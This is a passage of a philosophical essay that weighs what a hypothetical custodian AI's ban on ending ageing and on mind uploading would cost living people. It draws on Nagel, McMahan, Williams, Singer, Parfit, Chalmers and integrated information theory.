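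An AI capable of running the world would probably know far more biology than anyone does in 2026, so the loss depends mainly on whether ageing can be ended at all, and nobody knows. But the possible gain is so large that even a sceptic should expect a considerable loss. If people now alive had only a one in ten chance of getting the full 1,400 years without the ban, the ban would still deprive them of 136 years each on average.

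## Whether a much longer life would be a better one

Losing 1,400 years is bad for people only if those years would have been good for them. Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970) argues that death is bad because it deprives us of life's goods, such as perceiving, doing and thinking. Philosophers call this the deprivation account. Being dead isn't unpleasant and doesn't get worse with time, so Shakespeare is no worse off than Proust for having been dead three centuries longer. But more of life's goods is better than less, so Bach, who lived longer than Schubert, had more of them. On this account, a woman who dies at 80 when she could have lived well to 1,000 loses 920 good years.

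Epicurus argued that death can't harm people, because once they die, nobody is left to harm. Nagel answers with the case of an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant, while a custodian satisfies his few remaining desires. The man doesn't mind, but we pity him because of what he was and could have been. People living happily under a custodian AI could also suffer a loss they never noticed. The comparison is imperfect, since the injured man once had an adult mind, whereas these people would never have had a longer life.

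Douglas MacLean's *Longevity* (2024) describes Galen Strawson's view that death deprives us of nothing, at any age. Strawson thinks a future that someone never lives never belonged to her, so she can't lose it, just as a short piece of string hasn't been deprived of length. If he were right, an AI that let children die by withholding antibiotics would deprive them of nothing, which few people will accept.

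Nagel worries more about whether a limit that is normal for a species can be a misfortune. Blindness isn't one for a mole, and we call Keats's death at 25 tragic but not Tolstoy's at 82. Nagel replies that dying at 82, or even at 806, may still be terrible even if dying young is worse. He doesn't settle how realistic a possibility must be before missing it counts as a misfortune. But if a custodian AI knew how to end ageing and refused to, a longer life would be a realistic possibility. Dying of old age would then be more like the blindness of a patient whose surgeon won't operate than like that of a mole.

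If a woman of 88 dies of a stroke, she may seem to lose little, because something else would probably have killed her within a few years. *Death and the Value of Life* (McMahan, 1988) discusses the trouble such cases cause for the deprivation account, the view that death is bad because of the good life it takes away. The ban is no less harmful in these cases, because without it she could have avoided the other causes of death too.

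### Weak links to a distant self

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan argues that a person's stake in her future depends partly on how closely memories, intentions and character link her present mind to her future one. He calls this stake her time-relative interest. A newborn who dies loses more years than a woman of 20, but most people think the woman's death is worse. McMahan argues that this is because the baby has hardly any such links to the adult it would have become.

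Her present interest in living is the sum of *v*(*t*) × *c*(*t*) over all the years ahead, where *v*(*t*) is how good her life will be *t* years from now and *c*(*t*) is the strength of the links on a scale from 0 to 1. If every year is equally good and the links weaken by half every 50 years, the next 40 years count as about 31 years for a woman of 40, and the next 1,000 count as about 72. A ban that left her 40 years instead of 1,000 would therefore remove 57 per cent of her present interest in living. If every year counted in full, it would remove 96 per cent.

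Her loss looks larger if we judge it when she is dying at 80. The 960 years she could still have had then count as 72 years, because her links to the next few decades are as strong as they ever were. The same would be true if she had already lived for 500 years. McMahan's account therefore makes the loss much smaller when we judge it from the middle of an ordinary life, but it never makes dying of old age trivial for someone whose mind is intact.

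The links might also weaken more slowly or more quickly than this. Luca Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, expects people with very long lives to outgrow their commitments routinely, as we already outgrow some of ours. A treatment that preserved memories could help keep the links strong, but an AI that barred enhancement might also forbid that treatment.

### Boredom or becoming somebody else

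The best-known argument against living for ever is Bernard Williams's "The Makropulos Case" (1973). Williams takes the title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has drunk an elixir of life. As Williams tells it, she stopped ageing at 42 and is now 342. Everything leaves her bored and cold, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thinks Elina's boredom was inevitable. We have some desires only on the assumption that we will be alive anyway. MacLean, for example, would like a weekend at the beach next summer if he is still around, but that isn't why he wants to be around. Other desires, which Williams calls categorical, give us a reason to go on living, such as MacLean's lifelong wish to see St Petersburg, where his grandfather was born. If Elina's character stays the same, she has a limited stock of categorical desires and will eventually satisfy or abandon them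 all. If her character keeps changing, she may always have new ones, but the woman who has them will care about such different things that Elina has no reason now to want that woman's life.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures are repeatable. He calls projects that you complete once, such as climbing a mountain to prove that you can, "self-exhausting". But people go back to good food, music and sex all their lives. According to a summary of his argument on the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), these pleasures need not run out even in an endless life if people space them well. MacLean agrees, and sees no reason why anyone should tire of *Pride and Prejudice* if enough time passes between readings. His wife's uncle Wally met the same friends for breakfast at the same diner for decades and looked forward to it every day.

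Many desires also concern other people. In *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin distinguish wanting a pleasure for oneself from wanting it for a spouse or child. As long as people keep being born, there will be new people to want things for. A bored person can still have good reasons to live. In an example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020), a woman who runs a very effective campaign against malaria finds life utterly tedious but plainly has reason to carry on.

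Bostrom gives the usual reply to the objection about changing character, that growing up is good for children even though it changes them. McMahan's account makes this reply less convincing because it implies that a toddler's present interest in adult life is fairly weak. But a person who changes gradually is always strongly linked to her near-future self, so Elina could always have reason to want the next fifty years, even if she never had much reason to want to be alive in the year 3000.

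Williams's argument is also about endless life, but the ban forbids extensions far short of that. Even if every project must run out in infinite time, they need not all run out within a few centuries. Someone who read a new book every week for 300 years would finish fewer than 16,000, a small part of any large library. Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, reads Williams as arguing against radical life extension too, because any such life would at some point reach indifference. But if indifference set in at 300, someone who would otherwise have died at 80 would still gain 220 years.

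Elina could also choose to stop extending her life, and she did. Gorman concludes that some people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living forever, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The bet is much less risky for someone who can stop when she likes. If ending her life outright seemed too frightening or wrong, she could give up the treatment and grow old in the usual way.

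### Whether life needs a deadline

Kass makes a full case for accepting death in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001), named after the Jewish toast "to life". He admits he strongly wishes that no more of the people he loves would die, but he thinks mortality is good for each of us.

Kass asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more tennis, and whether Don Juan would feel better for having seduced 1,250 women instead of 1,000. Perhaps not, but people with more time could take up something else. And if twenty more years would add so little, losing twenty should do little harm, yet he sees no virtue in dying before one's natural span is over.

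Kass also thinks people need a deadline to take life seriously. Homer's gods are immortal, and they are frivolous and spend their time watching mortals. Kass makes exceptions for the best friendships and for the desire to understand, and says that for learning, a longer and more vigorous life "might be simply a boon". Those are large exceptions, since friendship and understanding are among the main things people would want the extra centuries for. He wonders whether flowers would be as beautiful if they didn't wither, but people also admire mountains, which last. His claim that immortals cannot be noble has the same weakness as Nussbaum's point about bravery, since people who don't age can still be killed.

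He is more persuasive about what experience does to people. After enough years, he says, little surprises us and injustice no longer makes us angry, however healthy we are. According to *Walker on Singer on longevity research* (2007), happiness seems to follow a U-shape, with its lowest point in the late thirties or early forties, so people don't simply grow wearier with age. But nobody has lived to 300 in good health, so we don't know whether this pattern would continue. If most people did become jaded by then, many might choose not to live longer, and they would lose less from the ban than the number of years suggests.

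Samuel Scheffler takes the argument further in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where he argues that an endless life would hardly be a human life at all. *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality* (Oskam and Buben, 2026) sets out his three reasons. First, we understand our lives as a series of stages, and an endless life would have no middle age. Second, our ideas of danger and safety depend on the possibility of dying. Third, we have to decide what matters to us because we don't have time for everything.

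Oskam and Buben answer that someone who could never die might still lose a friend's affection for good, and would have to live with that loss for ever. She would also miss chances, since nobody can become the world's greatest hot-dog eater once the contests have ended. Ferrero argues more generally that we have to choose because opportunities are scarce, and that they can be scarce even in an endless life. A woman offered two jobs in different cities on the same day has to turn one down, however long she expects to live.

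Scheffler also assumes that people either die or cannot die at all. People who had merely stopped ageing would fit neither case neatly, because an accident would eventually kill nearly all of them. His point about stages does apply to them, but the stages of life have changed before, and retirement is a fairly recent one. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he accepts that it is reasonable to fear death, and argues that our confidence in our values depends far more on other people surviving us than on our own survival. A custodian AI would at least guarantee that others survive us, since it keeps humanity alive.

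MacLean also doubts the value of extra years because he thinks that once a person has had a full life, living longer may satisfy her wishes but does not make her life more valuable. If Aunt Tillie and Uncle Joe both had full and happy lives, he argues, nobody would rate hers higher because she lived six years longer, just as finding one more self-portrait by Rembrandt doesn't make him a greater painter. A hedonist would say that Tillie's six happy years obviously count. MacLean is also considering only an extra 20 years, or 50 at most. He compares them to a third week added to a good fortnight in Spain, and he grants that a stay of three months or a year would be a different kind of trip with different goals. A life of 1,000 years would differ from ours at least as much. For example, someone could plant an oak wood and walk through it when the trees were 400 years old.

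### Fewer people living longer

If the world can support only so many people at once, longer lives leave room for fewer births. In 1991 the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer used this point to argue against developing an imaginary anti-ageing drug. As Blackford describes the case in an article for IEET (2009), the drug slows ageing from middle age and extends the average life from 75 years to 150. The extra years are well worth living but slightly less happy than the first 75, because people are less healthy and life has lost some of its freshness. Since people live twice as long, only half as many can be born.

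Suppose the world holds nine billion people, and a year of life is worth 10 before the age of 75 and 9 afterwards.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Births a year | 120 million | 60 million |
| Wellbeing in one life | 750 | 1,425 |
| Full lives in 150 years | 18 billion | 9 billion |
| Total wellbeing in 150 years | 13.5 trillion | 12.8 trillion |

Each person who takes the drug has a life almost twice as good, but total happiness falls by 5 per cent, so Singer concluded that nobody should develop it. Blackford thinks total happiness is the wrong test. He argues that a benevolent person would want whoever exists to have the best possible life, and wouldn't try to produce as much happiness as possible by adding more people. But if only the quality of lives mattered, a world of a thousand superb lives would be better than one of nine billion excellent ones. Blackford can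 avoid that result by also giving weight to other values, as he says we should.

We can generalise Singer's case. If a world holds *N* people at a time for *T* years, and an average year of life is worth *w*, the total wellbeing is *N* × *T* × *w*. The average lifespan, *L*, determines how many people share those years (*N* × *T* ÷ *L*) but doesn't affect the total. On the total view, ten lives of 100 years are as good as one life of 1,000 years. A ban on life extension then loses nothing unless it makes the average year worse or keeps the population smaller than it could have been.

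Long lives could well be better per year. If frailty makes the last ten years of an 80-year life half as good as the others, removing it would raise the average by about 7 per cent. People could also finish longer projects and would lose friends and relatives less often. But childhood might be the best part of life. In a stable population, more than a fifth of people are under 18 if everyone lives to 80, but under 2 per cent are if everyone lives to 1,000. Adults in that older world might well miss having children around. Kass thinks the wish to stay young is hostile to children, who are there to take our place.

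Most people don't think a new life simply makes up for one that ends. The philosopher John Broome, whom MacLean quotes, points out that we would rather save a baby than let her die and have her parents have another. But Broome is unsure whether giving a 100-year-old another 100 years would be better than having a new person live for 100. MacLean is sure it wouldn't be, given what it would cost at present. He thinks the reasons for saving a baby come from her unfulfilled potential and her parents' love for her, and that such reasons weaken as people grow old.

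Critical-level views favour longer lives more than the total view does, because they subtract the critical level from each life only once, however long it lasts. In Singer's case, subtracting 100 from the wellbeing of every life reduces the total to 11.7 trillion without the drug and 11.9 trillion with it, which makes the drug the better option. Any critical level above 75, a tenth of the wellbeing in an ordinary life, reverses Singer's conclusion.

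The loss is clearest on person-affecting views. People who are never born because others live longer have no complaint, while everyone who dies of old age under the ban loses centuries. Singer later took a more favourable view of life extension. In *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1000 Years* (2012), he suggests that fewer, longer lives may be better because only those who are born know what death deprives them of. He also thinks that even a small chance of success makes anti-ageing research a better investment than some much better-funded medical research. The ban on life extension is therefore a huge loss to the people who live under it, but perhaps only a small loss of total wellbeing.

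### Old rulers and new ideas

Longer lives could also make society worse. The philosopher John K. Davis warns in the World Economic Forum's *The ethical implications of living longer* (2018) that dictators might live far too long, societies might become too conservative, and the rich might gain extra centuries to add to their advantages.

Davis thinks the inequality would be unjust but doesn't justify a ban, which would make some people worse off without making anyone better off. There also aren't enough organs for everyone who needs a transplant, but nobody proposes banning transplants. He accepts that people who can't get the treatment suffer a subtle harm. If someone had a 20 per cent chance of another 100 years, he suggests, she loses 20 more years by dying than she otherwise would. Oddly, this measure makes each death seem a smaller loss under a permanent ban, because the ban removes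 any chance of the extra years.

Davis's qualified defence of life extension in *New Methuselahs* relies on limiting how many children people have, rather than how long they live, to prevent overpopulation. One objection, which Davis tries to answer in *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, is that societies would probably fail to enforce the limits. An AI able to stop everyone on Earth from slowing their ageing could presumably enforce a limit on births instead, though many people would find that just as hard to bear.

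The objection that longer lives would slow the turnover of people is harder to dismiss. MacLean compares a world where everyone lives in good health to 80 with one of the same size where everyone lives to 100, and prefers the first because it has more young people and more room for immigrants. He thinks new people improve a culture's music, food and probably most other things. There is some evidence for this in science. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found that when an eminent life scientist died early, researchers who had never worked with that scientist began publishing markedly more in the scientist's field.

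But the newcomers needed the eminent scientist to stop dominating the field, which can happen while the scientist is alive. MacLean's own comparison is with universities that make professors retire. People who stayed healthy for centuries might resist giving up their posts, and in a democracy they could outvote the young. Under a custodian AI, however, no human dictator could keep power for ever, because the AI already has it. The AI could make people leave important jobs after thirty years and still let them live for another nine hundred.

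## Whether a person survives being uploaded

Uploading could extend lives much further than ending ageing would, and it accounts for nearly all the years in the largest estimates of what living people could lose. But if a woman has her brain copied into a computer, she gets those years only if the upload is her. If it is somebody else with her memories, she has gained nothing for herself and may have died in the process. Some philosophers doubt that an upload would be conscious, but this problem arises even if it is.

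### Three procedures

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three ways to upload a mind. In one, destructive uploading, technicians would freeze the brain, cut it into layers, record the neurons and connections in each, and load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave. Nothing usable would remain of the original brain. Many people expect this method to become feasible first. Another, non-destructive uploading, would record the same detail without harming the brain, but when Chalmers wrote, no foreseeable scanner could do this.

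In gradual uploading, a tiny robot would attach itself to a neuron, learn to imitate it and take its place. The process repeats until no neurons are left, by which point a computer linked to the body by radio may be doing all the processing. If each replacement behaves exactly like the neuron it replaces, the patient goes on talking as usual and might not notice any change.

### What each theory of identity implies

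An upload could be exactly like the original person and still not be her. If someone killed you and spared a twin who matched you molecule for molecule, you would still be dead. Philosophers have developed theories of personal identity to explain what else it takes for a later person to be you.

On biological theories, a person survives only as long as her brain or her living body does. On psychological theories, she survives if her later memories, intentions and character follow from her earlier ones in the right way. On further-fact theories, her survival consists in something beyond biological and psychological continuity, such as the persistence of a soul. If so, we could know everything about the brain and mind of an upload and still not know whether it was her.

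| Theory | Destructive uploading | Non-destructive uploading | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | She dies | She survives in her own body, and the upload is someone else | She dies once too little living brain remains |
| Psychological | She survives as the upload | Both continue her mind, but she can't be two people | She survives |
| Further-fact | Unknown | Unknown, though most people would guess that she stays in her body | Unknown, but survival is plausible if her stream of consciousness never breaks |

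Psychological theorists need an extra rule for cases where two later beings could each be the original person. Closest-continuer theorists say that a person is whichever later being is most closely related to her. She would then be the person in the old body if it survived, and the upload if it did not.

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 44 per cent of the philosophers who answered in 2020 favoured a psychological view of personal identity, 19 per cent a biological view and 15 per cent a further-fact view. On uploading, 54 per cent said it was death and about 27 per cent said it was survival. For a teletransporter, which destroys a person and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter, 40 per cent said death and 35 per cent said survival. Doubts about whether computers can be conscious probably explain some of the difference, since the teletransporter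 produces a living brain and uploading does not.

Philosophers' answers vary widely with their theory of personal identity. In a smaller 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 67 per cent of those with a psychological view thought people would survive the teletransporter, compared with 33 per cent of those with a further-fact view and 12 per cent of those with a biological one. The PhilPapers question describes uploading only as "brain replaced by digital emulation", so some respondents may have imagined a gradual process and others a sudden one.

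### Two arguments about Dave

Chalmers gives one argument for pessimism and one for optimism. For the first, suppose technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him and use the scan to create an upload. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and friends, and it seems natural to say that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. Now suppose the technicians had destroyed Dave's body after the scan. DigiDave would be exactly the same. If DigiDave isn't Dave when BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could make DigiDave Dave.

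A closest-continuer theorist can say that Dave survives as DigiDave if BioDave is destroyed, because DigiDave then has no rival. But this makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to another body, perhaps thousands of miles from the computer. If Dave were identical to both BioDave and DigiDave, they would be identical to each other, even while one was swimming and the other was doing algebra. Chalmers thinks optimists about uploading should say that Dave has divided, and survives as both without being identical to either.

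The optimistic argument starts with doctors replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that work in exactly the same way. They replace another 1 per cent each month until, after 100 months, no neurons remain. It is hard to believe that any one of these steps kills Dave, and if none does, the fully uploaded man is Dave. Anyone who thinks he died in month 50, say, faces the same question about smaller and smaller parts of that month's work. In the end, they must say that replacing a single neuron killed him, although people lose neurons all the time.

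The doctors could also work faster. If Dave survives when the process takes 100 months, he presumably survives when it takes a few hours or minutes. At the limit, they replace the whole brain at once, which amounts to destructive uploading, so he should survive that too.

One objection to this argument is that survival comes in degrees and Dave fades away over the 100 months. Chalmers replies that the matter in our brains is also replaced over the years, and we don't think this slowly kills us. He thinks pessimists do better to accept that a person survives gradual uploading and reject the step from there to surviving instant uploading. Most people think a ship remains the same ship when shipwrights replace its planks one at a time, but that a replica built from scratch is a new ship. Similarly, the stages in between might carry a person's identity from the old brain to the new one.

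*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) argues that the two procedures are equivalent, so a person survives both or neither. Chalmers is less sure. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo destructive scan-and-copy. His caution makes sense even for someone who finds Wiley and Koene convincing, because the gradual method offers the same chance of survival if they are right and possibly a better one if they are wrong.

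Replacing a brain in small steps would also make it hard for an AI to ban uploading but allow medicine. If doctors could replace the 1 per cent of a brain that a stroke had destroyed, a patient who had enough strokes would end up as an upload.

### Surviving as two people

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Derek Parfit imagines a man who often travels to Mars by teletransporter. A new model scans him without destroying his body but damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days. His replica calls from Mars to console him. The replica loves the man's wife, will help to bring up the children and will finish the book the man is writing. Parfit argues that the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would find very little comfort in it.

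Parfit's main argument, first set out in *Personal Identity* (1971), starts from the fact that people have survived with half their brain destroyed. If surgeons moved half of your brain into a new body and destroyed the other half, you would presumably survive. Now suppose they move each half into a different body, and both patients wake up with your character and memories. You can't be both of them, since they are two people who might live on different continents and one day fail to recognise each other. You can't be just one of them, because nothing favours one over the other. It seems to follow that you are neither, and so have not survived.

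After the operation, your relation to each of the two resulting people is the same as if the other half of your brain had been destroyed, and in that case you would have survived. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. He compares someone who regards the operation as death to a man who thinks that taking a drug to double his years of life would be death. The only difference is that after the operation the extra years run side by side.

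Parfit concludes that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter in survival, rather than identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. These links can be strong or weak and can connect you to several later people at once, whereas identity is all or nothing and can hold between you and only one later person. McMahan relied on a similar idea when he argued that a person's stake in her distant future shrinks as the links to it weaken.

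If Parfit is right, the question of which Dave is the real one matters much less than it seems. A woman dying of old age could then get most of what she would want from living on by being uploaded, even if the upload were not strictly her, and a ban would prevent this.

However, each of the two patients in Parfit's division case has half of the original brain, whereas an upload has none of it. Someone could agree that division preserves what matters in survival and still deny that uploading does. Parfit's case shows that what matters can be preserved without identity, but he needs a further argument to show that psychological links are enough without any of the brain that used to sustain them.

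Someone who accepts this view may also have less reason to want to be uploaded. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that the usual reasons for wanting to become posthuman assume that our own survival matters in the way most people think it does. But transhumanists defend uploading by saying that a person is only a pattern, and on that view it is less clear why survival should matter so much. A transhumanist can reply that people have more particular reasons to want a future, such as finishing a symphony or seeing how their grandchildren turn out, and that these don't depend on any deep fact about identity.

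### Whether a person can move as data

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both destructive and gradual uploading. They point out that someone who uploaded from Australia to a computer in the United States would get there without passing through anywhere in between, and they think that objects do not move like this. Chalmers replied that a university can move to another town the moment its governors issue a decree, and that a database can move from one machine to another. These examples show that there is no general rule against such jumps, but a university exists partly because people agree that it does, which is less obviously true of a person.

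Corabi and Schneider find the same jump in gradual uploading, at the moment when the computer assembles the data and the copy comes into existence. But Chalmers's procedure has no such moment, because the brain goes from wholly biological to 99 per cent biological, then 98, and Dave changes location one neuron at a time. Corabi and Schneider also argue that if gradual uploading preserved a stream of consciousness, technicians could preserve the same stream in two computers at once. Chalmers treats that as another case of division, which is puzzling but no more so than dividing a brain.

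Eric Olson asks how someone could be destroyed and yet continue in a computer. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater thinks this would be possible only if a mind were an abstract object, like a novel, which survives the burning of its manuscript because it also exists in every other copy. One person could then have many instances. Most theories of identity instead treat a mind as a particular thing, more like the manuscript than the novel. On those theories, uploading would send a description of the person and leave the person behind, just as a fax machine sends the words of a letter but not the sheet of paper.

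But some particular things can change their material completely. Two chess players can adjourn a game and finish it the next day on another board, and it is still the same game. If a mind is more like a game than a manuscript, it might move to a computer without being abstract. Psychological theorists could give this reply, though the example doesn't show that minds are like games.

Michael Cerullo accepts that one mind can continue in several places, and bases his theory of branching identity on this. In this theory, a person's consciousness continues in any being that has at least half of her psychological structure. He chose half because people who lose one side of their brain seem to remain themselves. If Dave is uploaded non-destructively, the biological Dave and the uploaded Dave therefore have an equal claim to be his continuation. Cerullo grants that this is hard to imagine, but thinks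 we should expect this difficulty because our ancestors never had to deal with people who divided.

Cerullo's main argument is a thought experiment in which a patient's neurons and their artificial replacements take turns running her mind, switching every 30 milliseconds. If only the neurons could keep her in existence, she would vanish and a new person would appear many times a second, often halfway through a sentence. Yet the patient would keep talking normally and could never report that anything was wrong. Cerullo finds this absurd. The example makes the biological view look strange but doesn't refute it, because a defender of that view might answer that nobody would notice the changes if each new person had all the memories of the last.

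Cerullo's theory supports much the same practical decisions as Parfit's, since both imply that Dave has good reason to care about DigiDave. Cerullo also claims that Dave's own stream of consciousness continues in both the original Dave and DigiDave. People who already doubt uploading are unlikely to accept this stronger claim.

### Agar's wager

Nicholas Agar argues in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011) that people should refuse to upload even if they think it would probably work. He calls this Searle's wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who holds that computers manipulate symbols without understanding anything. Kurzweil expects computers to think. A person who refuses to upload stays alive whichever of them is right. If she uploads, she gets a much faster mind and a longer life if Kurzweil is right, but if Searle is right, she dies and a machine without consciousness takes her place.

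Agar models his argument against uploading on Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite. Nothing in Agar's version is infinite, so he has to consider probabilities. He imagines a person who is 80 per cent sure that computers can think, and argues that the remaining 20 per cent is enough to make uploading irrational. If she also thinks that a conscious upload has only a 50 per cent chance of being her, her chance of surviving falls to 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5).

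We can put the choice as a formula. If *p* is her chance of surviving, *U* is the value to her of a successful upload and *B* is the value of the life she would have if she refused, uploading is the better bet when *p* × *U* is greater than *B*, or

*p* > *B* ÷ *U*

Agar thinks staying biological (*B*) will be worth nearly as much as a successful upload (*U*). He expects medicine to defeat ageing before anyone can upload a brain, since uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain and a way to turn all of it into computation. People who could upload would therefore already have very long, healthy lives to lose. He also thinks the extra benefits of uploading would matter less to these people than their size suggests. Most people would prefer a one in ten chance of $1 million to a one in a thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payout is the same. Similarly, people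 who could already live for centuries and learn languages with ease might not care much about thinking a million times faster. If staying biological is worth 90 to someone and a successful upload is worth 100, she should upload only if her chance of survival is above 90 per cent.

Neil Levy objects in *Searle's Wager* that we can't avoid everything that might kill us, because too many ordinary actions might. This is a good reply to Agar's claim that anyone less than certain should refuse, since people drive to dinner knowing they could crash. But nobody would drive to dinner at a 20 per cent risk of death, though people do accept such a risk for surgery when they would otherwise die soon.

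Agar makes an exception for people with terminal illnesses. If uploading came before the cure for ageing, he says, it could be rational for them because they would have little or nothing to lose. Under a custodian AI that also forbade life extension, everyone who lived long enough would eventually have that little to lose. His wager is therefore a good defence of a ban on uploading only if the AI lets people stop ageing.

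### What the ban costs one person

The table below shows what an existing person would lose if an AI barred destructive uploading. We assume a successful upload is worth 100 to her, a biological life without ageing 90, as someone who agreed with Agar might say, forty more ordinary years 10, and death 0. The loss is how much more uploading is worth to her than her alternative, or zero if it is worth less.

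| Chance that she survives uploading | Ageing cured | Forty ordinary years left | Already dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 25% | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 80% | 0 | 70 | 80 |
| 95% | 5 | 85 | 95 |

The person in Agar's example, who is 80 per cent sure, loses nothing from the ban if ageing has been cured. If she is dying, she loses four-fifths of the value of a successful upload. The middle column applies only if she must decide now. If she can wait, she can live out her forty years and upload when she is dying, so she loses as much from the ban as someone who is already dying.

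The zeros in the column for people who don't age depend heavily on the figure of 90. If every year of life counted equally, and people who don't age lived 1,400 more years on average while uploads lived 10,000, the biological life would be worth only 14. A person with an 80 per cent chance of surviving uploading would then lose 66 under the ban.

If an upload is only a replacement, the top row applies, and the ban takes nothing from anyone who exists. It may save lives, because some people would upload in the mistaken belief that they would survive. A woman who did this at 40 would lose 10 if she would otherwise have aged normally, and 90 if not. Someone in her last hours would lose almost nothing by trying.

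Non-destructive copying avoids the wager because it puts the original at no risk. Agar still opposes it because he fears that the copies would become too powerful to live on fair terms with biological humans. On a biological view of survival, a copy is worth no more to the original person than any other person who cares about the same things would be. If Parfit is right, having a copy live on after her death would be about as good for her as surviving, so a ban on copying would deprive her of a safeguard against death even if she never aged.

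People who die before uploading becomes possible might still benefit from it later. Chalmers notes that people can already pay to have their brains frozen, although nobody knows whether freezing preserves enough information to recover a mind. He also thinks a very advanced AI might rebuild someone from old scans, recordings and letters, which on an optimistic view would be like waking them from a long coma. A permanent ban would rule out both, so even some people who died before it began could lose by it.

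## Whether uploaded minds would be conscious and can be built

None of these benefits would be worth much if uploads had no experiences. The longtermist estimate also depends on digital minds being conscious, because nearly all of its 10^54 life-years are digital. If digital minds feel nothing, a ban on uploading would do good by saving lives and leaving more resources for living people. Hoel fears that unconscious machines could replace us entirely, which he calls "the extinction of the light of consciousness from the universe".

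### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that any system organised in the same way as a conscious brain would have the same experiences, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. By organisation, he means how a system's parts affect one another, described in enough detail to determine how the system would behave. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

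Suppose he is wrong, and a silicon copy of a man's brain works exactly as the original does but feels nothing. Surgeons could turn the man into this copy by gradual uploading, replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that work the same way. At the start, the man is at a basketball game with a headache, seeing bright red uniforms. By the end he feels nothing, so his experience must either stop suddenly or fade gradually along the way.

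If the man's experience stops suddenly as silicon replaces his neurons, replacing a single neuron could end a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers says no known law of nature has such a break. If his experience fades instead, then halfway through he sees dull pink instead of red, and his headache is only a twinge. But his brain is still organised as before, so he goes on complaining about his head and admiring the bright uniforms. He is thinking clearly and paying attention, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience wouldn't fade and the silicon copy would be conscious.

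Searle imagined that such a patient might go blind and want to cry out, but hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient would have a new belief and a new desire that none of the changes in his brain could produce.

The fading argument leaves open whether the copy would see blue where the man saw red. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument is meant to rule this out. Suppose the copy would see blue. If surgeons replaced the brain a tenth at a time, at least one of the steps from red to blue would be big enough to notice. They could install both versions of that tenth, neurons and silicon, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the colour the patient saw when he looked at an apple, but he wouldn't notice, because the rest of his brain would receive the same signals either way. Chalmers thinks this is absurd. But if anyone ran the experiment,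 the patient would report a constant red whether or not his experience had changed, so his report couldn't show whether it had.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes how people who think consciousness requires living neurons can answer the argument. If the experience of watching the game is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, the pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it gradually becomes unclear whether the thing that has it still counts as a brain. Halfway through, there is no fact of the matter about whether the man has his original vivid experience, and he definitely has no fainter one. He therefore never mistakes a faded experience for a vivid one, and no single replacement ends his experience. This reply shows that someone can consistently reject Chalmers's conclusion, but it gives no independent reason to think that neurons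 are necessary.

### Integrated information theory

An ordinary computer's processors would work through billions of stored numbers representing neurons, rather than using a separate chip for each neuron. Chalmers thinks such a system could still be conscious. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who passes on messages, then letting these people take over one another's jobs until one person does everything and keeps written records of every neuron's state. He argues that if the records still affect one another in the right pattern, the whole system has the original experiences. Many people find this much harder to believe than the case in which a chip replaces each neuron.

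The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) supports their doubts. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much more a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states than its parts do separately. Under IIT, a group of parts is conscious only if its Φ is higher than that of any overlapping group. When two people talk, for example, each is conscious but the pair is not. A network in which signals travel only forwards has a Φ of zero, however intelligent its output.

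In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch consider a computer that simulates every neuron and synapse in the relevant part of a human brain. They argue that whether the computer is conscious depends only on its physical machinery, since simulating a brain no more produces consciousness than simulating a star bends space around the computer. Each component of a digital circuit connects to only a few others, so they suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny groups with very low Φ. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares small, simple systems with a basic computer that simulates them perfectly. It shows that, according to IIT, the computer does not have the same experience as the system it simulates, whatever that system's function.

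IIT fits some of the evidence from sleep and anaesthesia, when regions of the cortex interact more weakly and people lose consciousness. This suggests that integration matters in brains, but it does not test what the theory implies about computers. IIT also implies that a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory has a trace of experience, which many people consider a reason to reject the theory. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Murray Shanahan argues against IIT using a case in which a person's neurons are gradually replaced. IIT's defenders have to accept that the person's experience could disappear during the replacement while everything they said stayed the same.

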